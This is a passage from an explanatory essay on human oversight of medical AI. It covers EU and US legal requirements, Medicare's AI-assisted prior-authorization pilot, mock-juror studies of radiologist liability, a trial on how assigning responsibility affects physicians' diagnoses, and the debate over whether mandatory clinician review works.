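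These results help to show when compensation is likely, though they do not give a rate that a hospital could apply to AI. In a 2000 review of research on safety rules, James Hedlund suggested that people compensate only if they notice the measure, it affects them, and they have both a reason and the freedom to behave differently. Anti-lock brakes met these conditions, since a taxi driver could feel the difference and earn more by driving faster. A girl of 11 vaccinated against a cancer she might develop decades later had little reason to change her behaviour.

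A human reviewer of medical AI may resemble the brakes more than the vaccine, because a busy doctor who knows that a colleague will also read the AI's output can save time by reading it less closely. Nobody may be watching whether she does. A reviewer may also catch a smaller share of errors as her workload grows, unless the hospital gives her more time, whereas a seat belt works however carelessly someone drives. If the doctors in the example delegate 70% of their cases instead of 20%, the reviewer has three and a half times as many to check, and patients depend more on her catching errors.

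An audit that patients and doctors never hear about should not make them less careful, because they cannot react to a check they do not know exists. It also cannot persuade a reluctant patient to use the AI.

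## Legal duties and blame for the human who signs

The law sometimes limits a hospital's choice of how closely a person checks its AI. Some laws require a human role, and if a patient is harmed, a court may ask whether the person in that role was careful enough. Most of these laws specify whether a person can step in or must decide, but few address how well that person checks.

### What the law requires

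The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI, a class that includes many medical devices. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, with amendments up to July 2026, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
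- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

These duties fall first on the maker. Another article of the Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each medical output. It requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a human on the loop could be enough for some medical uses.

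The AI Act's clause on automation bias is unusual because it concerns a state of mind. An inspector can check whether the manual warns about over-reliance, but not whether a doctor still remembers the warning by her sixtieth scan. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on makers and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. One part of that context, the number of scans a hospital gives each radiologist, is outside the maker's control.

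The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency generally falls under the first date, and AI in medical devices under the second.

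Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives European patients the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision can use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

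EU data protection law restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing. For a decision to fall outside this rule, 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change it. A decision may therefore still count as solely automated if a doctor approves every output without reading it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A hospital whose doctors almost always follow an AI's risk score might face the same argument, although the case did not concern medicine.

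In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision-support software can depend on whether a human can review its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, however easy it is to check.

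This test depends on what the software allows, not on what doctors do with it. A company can meet it by showing the software's sources and reasoning on the screen, even if few doctors read them. In the sepsis simulation, physicians looked more often at the recommendation when it was unsafe, but not significantly more at the explanations. The reasons in a language model's output may also not be what produced its answer.

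Some state laws require a clinician to decide. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may use software in the review, but the software may not make that decision. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or conducting therapy with clients, and a licensed therapist must review and approve any treatment plan the AI produces. Utah, by contrast, has waived its rules for the pilot of AI prescription renewals.

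| Law | Who must comply | Role of the person | Must a person decide each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI | Able to understand, override and stop it | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the decision | Takes a meaningful part, or intervenes on request | Yes, for significant decisions, unless an exception applies |
| 21st Century Cures Act | Makers seeking the exemption | Able to review the basis of a recommendation | No |
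| California | Health insurers | Decides on medical necessity | Yes, to refuse, delay or change care |
| Illinois | Therapists and providers of therapy | Conducts therapy, approves treatment plans | Yes |

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Even when a law requires a clinician to decide, people can still dispute whether she really did. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, traditionally paid for most care without requiring approval first. Private insurers often require it, a practice known as prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing prior authorization in six states through its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model. Six companies use AI to help review requests for services such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy,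 according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Doctors can skip the request, but CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that their claim then goes through a medical review before Medicare pays.

CMS says that appropriately licensed clinicians, not software, determine every recommendation not to pay, using standardised, evidence-based procedures. It also says that coverage has not changed and that the pilot excludes emergencies and services where delay would put patients at substantial risk. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Abe Sutton, the official in charge, says the aim is to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. The agency has reason to worry about waste, since a government inspector found that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

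For several years, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours each way every quarter for an injection that eases his back pain. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval under Medicare's AI programme. He had to come back about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving. In Washington State, Maheetha Bharadwaj, a doctor training in urology, saw the programme refuse nerve stimulators to several patients with severe incontinence. She told Jessica Fu, in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, that she did not want an AI program deciding whether a patient crying in front of her deserved one.

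Both accounts could be accurate. A clinician may sign every refusal while the AI largely determines which requests she sees and what she notices in them, and a patient may wait weeks whether a clinician or the AI decides. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that a clinician's final decision is too weak a safeguard because clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to the AI. Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The newsletter, which is critical of the programme, gives an estimate that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt.

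The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. According to EFF, two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance, but the law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that the agency's findings concerned timeliness and operations, not the AI's accuracy.

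The denial counts cannot show whether a human really decides. A count could be high because careful clinicians receive many unjustified requests, because clinicians accept the AI's assessment without reading it, or because doctors' offices leave out a form. Better evidence would be how long a clinician spends on each file, how often she departs from the AI's assessment, and how many refusals a reviewer who has not seen that assessment upholds. A clinician can sign a refusal after doing very little work. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a private insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed that account of its process.

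The companies also have a financial interest in the outcome. EFF alleges that they can collect up to 20% of the savings from denied claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. Under its payment rules, CMS withholds payment for any denial that a patient or doctor overturns through a claims appeal, and may recover money it has already paid. This protects only those who appeal, so if 20 of every 100 denials were wrong and patients overturned four, the company would still collect on the other 16. EFF adds that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5% to 10%.

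The programme has reduced care, though nobody yet knows whether that was good for patients. A research letter in JAMA by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. Between January and June 2026, visits for the back-pain injections fell 15.0% relative to the baseline, and visits for the other services fell 19.5%. Neprash says in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) that they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

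State law offers patients little help here. Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* reports that Washington, Texas and Arizona, all WISeR states, bar AI alone from refusing care as medically unnecessary. But state insurance laws generally do not govern traditional Medicare, and even if they did, these bans would probably not stop a refusal that a clinician had signed.

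### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Lawsuits raise the same question after the harm has happened. Few courts have yet ruled on a doctor's use of AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published one such experiment in 2025. Two groups, of 652 and 682 people, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about AI and asked whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who answered no, siding with the patient.

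| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and half of its alerts are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found was judged significantly more harshly than one who had no AI. If the AI missed it too, the radiologist was not blamed significantly less. Telling people the AI's error rates reduced the blame in both situations, though less when the case involved cancer. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic, and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

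Lawyers can cite different error rates for the same software. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, the software cleared 860, of which 5 (0.6%) contained a bleed. It raised alerts on the other 140, of which 95 (68%) were false. A radiologist sued for agreeing with a mistaken all-clear can cite the first rate, and one sued for dismissing a correct alert can cite the second. The patient's lawyer could answer that the software finds nine bleeds in ten.

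In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a 2026 study in *Nature Health*, 282 people read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the AI's result, and missed the bleed both times. Among participants who read the first version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) who read the second.

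The difference is 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which used the same case. Reading twice may therefore remove most of the penalty for contradicting a correct AI. The researchers did not test why, but participants may have taken the first reading as a sign of diligence.

Besides accuracy, liability and patient trust are reasons for a hospital to have its doctors judge a case before they see the AI's suggestion. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. A hurried first reading might bring the same legal benefit if the record showed only that it took place. Patients in the German experiments trusted a suggested diagnosis more when the doctor had formed her own view beforehand. Evidence that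 this order helps doctors catch more AI errors is much weaker.

*When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) reports that Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, sees growing pressure on radiologists not to disagree with AI. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert may face a jury, whereas following a false alarm usually means an extra scan or a biopsy for the patient. If fear of blame leads radiologists to dismiss fewer alerts, correct or false, they will wrongly overrule the AI less often but also follow more of its false alarms.

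In treatment decisions, too, people judge doctors more favorably when they follow AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and added German physicians and members of the German public. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

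| Decision | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected the standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted the non-standard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected the non-standard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident slip on a seven-point scale.)

A doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation of the standard dose departs from both the AI and ordinary practice. Averaging across the four cases separates these two influences. Following the AI added about 0.4 points among US adults, 0.5 among German physicians and 0.2 among German adults. Giving the standard dose added about 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 in the same groups, though the physicians' 0.2 could be due to chance. German physicians therefore seem to have given the AI's advice more weight than the German public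 did, but they came from only four academic hospitals. All the averages are above the middle of the scale, so most participants probably considered each decision defensible.

Mock jurors read a page or two, do not hear experts cross-examined and do not deliberate. Most real malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which facts lawyers will want to raise than of how often doctors will lose.

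### Telling physicians who is responsible

The prospect of blame could also affect how carefully clinicians work. Liu and Wu tested this in an online trial in China, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups, excluded nine who failed attention checks, and analysed the other 96, with 24 in each group.

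Each physician read a statement about how physicians and AI developers share responsibility, then diagnosed ten written cases from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, physicians gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, saw a diagnosis with reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could change their own answer if the two differed. One group had full responsibility for the outcome, and another shared it equally with the AI side. A "dynamic" group saw a question about responsibility on screen when physician and AI disagreed. A control group received no allocation of responsibility.

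| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The gap runs from 0 to 1, and a smaller gap means physicians' confidence was closer to how often they were right. The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (plausible range 4 to 21). The equal-sharing group had a significantly larger gap than the control group, and perhaps lower accuracy. Full responsibility made no measurable difference, but with 24 physicians per group, the trial could have missed a change of nine points in either direction.

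Physicians could have a small gap without knowing which of their answers were wrong. The averages are so low that Liu and Wu presumably compared each physician's overall confidence with overall accuracy. On that measure, a physician who felt 70% sure of every diagnosis and got seven out of ten right would have a gap of zero.

The trial also leaves open why the dynamic group did better. Physicians in both the equal and the dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control group, yet accuracy rose in the dynamic group and fell in the equal group. A prompt that appears at the moment of disagreement might help even if it doesn't mention responsibility. Comparing it with a neutral prompt, such as "please check again", would test this. Without GPT-5.2's own accuracy on the ten cases, readers can't tell whether the dynamic group rejected more bad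 advice or accepted more good advice. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they warn that clinicians may stop noticing such prompts over time. They preregistered their plan before the trial but entered it in a clinical trial registry only afterwards.

The prompt is also limited as a safeguard because it appears only when the physician and the AI disagree. If both make the same mistake, the physician isn't prompted to reconsider.

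### The moral crumple zone

The physicians in this trial could at least read in advance who was responsible, whereas people who work with automated systems often find out only after an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined this pattern in a 2019 article on "moral crumple zones", the term that Crootof and colleagues adopt for reviewers who take the blame when technology fails. In Elish's account, blaming an operator who has little control over the system protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

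Elish drew on accidents outside medicine. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on the control panel had led them to think an open valve was closed. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, attention centred on the pilots' errors. The autopilot had disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

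The signing clinician can end up in a similar position. Suppose a hospital doubles the number of scans each radiologist must approve, and one of them misses a bleed that the software also missed. Her name is on the report, but the names of the manager who set the workload and the company that chose the software's threshold are not. The idea does not excuse everyone who signs. A radiologist with enough time, a clear image and a correct warning had real control, and it is fair to ask why she dismissed the warning.

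The mock-juror experiments are only partial evidence for the crumple zone. They show that an AI's correct answer can increase the blame on a doctor, but participants judged only the radiologist and could not blame the hospital or the software company. A direct test would vary how much time and information the radiologist had and let participants divide the damages among all three. It would be strong evidence for Elish's account if the radiologist's share stayed the same however little control she had.

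### The argument over mandatory review

The strongest recent case for keeping clinicians responsible is a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that treatment is different because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, so good care sometimes departs from the technically correct answer, and someone must be accountable for that choice. A clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

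Having something to lose does not always improve judgment, however. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a biopsy because the AI suggested it, when she would otherwise have reassured the patient. Liu and Wu also found no gain from assigning physicians full responsibility, although they did so through a statement on a screen, which is a poor substitute for facing a patient again. Parsons and Rodman consider ownership real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. Their argument therefore supports a doctor who discusses treatment with her patient, but not one who clears a queue of finished reports.

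Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, criticized human oversight requirements in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. In his view, requiring it does harm because it makes faulty algorithms look safe enough to use and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

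Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) make a similar charge about medicine in *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ. In their example, a specialist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's answer, the patient may undergo needless and possibly harmful procedures. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the nodule proves to be cancer. They argue that this arrangement makes clinicians, who already lack time, the final guarantors of software whose workings they cannot see, and so moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

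Defenders of review can reply that its success depends on the task. Intensive care physicians stopped 83% of dangerous doses in a simulation, while people classifying heart sounds did little better than chance against a failing AI. The thyroid specialist is also in a good position to disagree with the AI, since she did the scan herself and can look again, whereas no developer or regulator sees that nodule. Green's evidence comes from government algorithms, many of them unrelated to patient care. But if success depends on the task, someone has to show that review works for a given task before relying on it, which is Green's main demand. Developers could also remain responsible for errors a clinician cannot see, such as an allergy missing from a summary, while she answers for those she could have caught.

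Nicholson Price, a law professor, doubts that health systems can count on a clinician to oversee AI at each visit, particularly in places with no clinicians to spare. He told Michigan Law that a tool that does an eye specialist's work loses its value if an eye specialist has to check its answers. Where a hospital keeps a person in the loop, he thinks it should state whether her job is to verify the result or to explain it kindly, give her the means to do that job, and monitor how well she and the AI perform together. Elsewhere, he would accept that some systems have no human in the loop and set standards for them.

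Monitoring is the weak point in this plan. A large teaching hospital can track its software's errors, but, as Price acknowledges, the clinics that most need a tool that works without a specialist are the least able to do so, so he wants shared standards and outside help. A system with no clinician also leaves an injured patient unsure whom to hold responsible. One solution is for the company to accept liability for its software's performance, as Michael Abràmoff has said the company he founded does for the diabetic eye-screening software that the FDA authorised in 2018. But this compensates only patients who discover the mistake, and a patient whom the software wrongly clears may not learn of it until her sight begins to fail.
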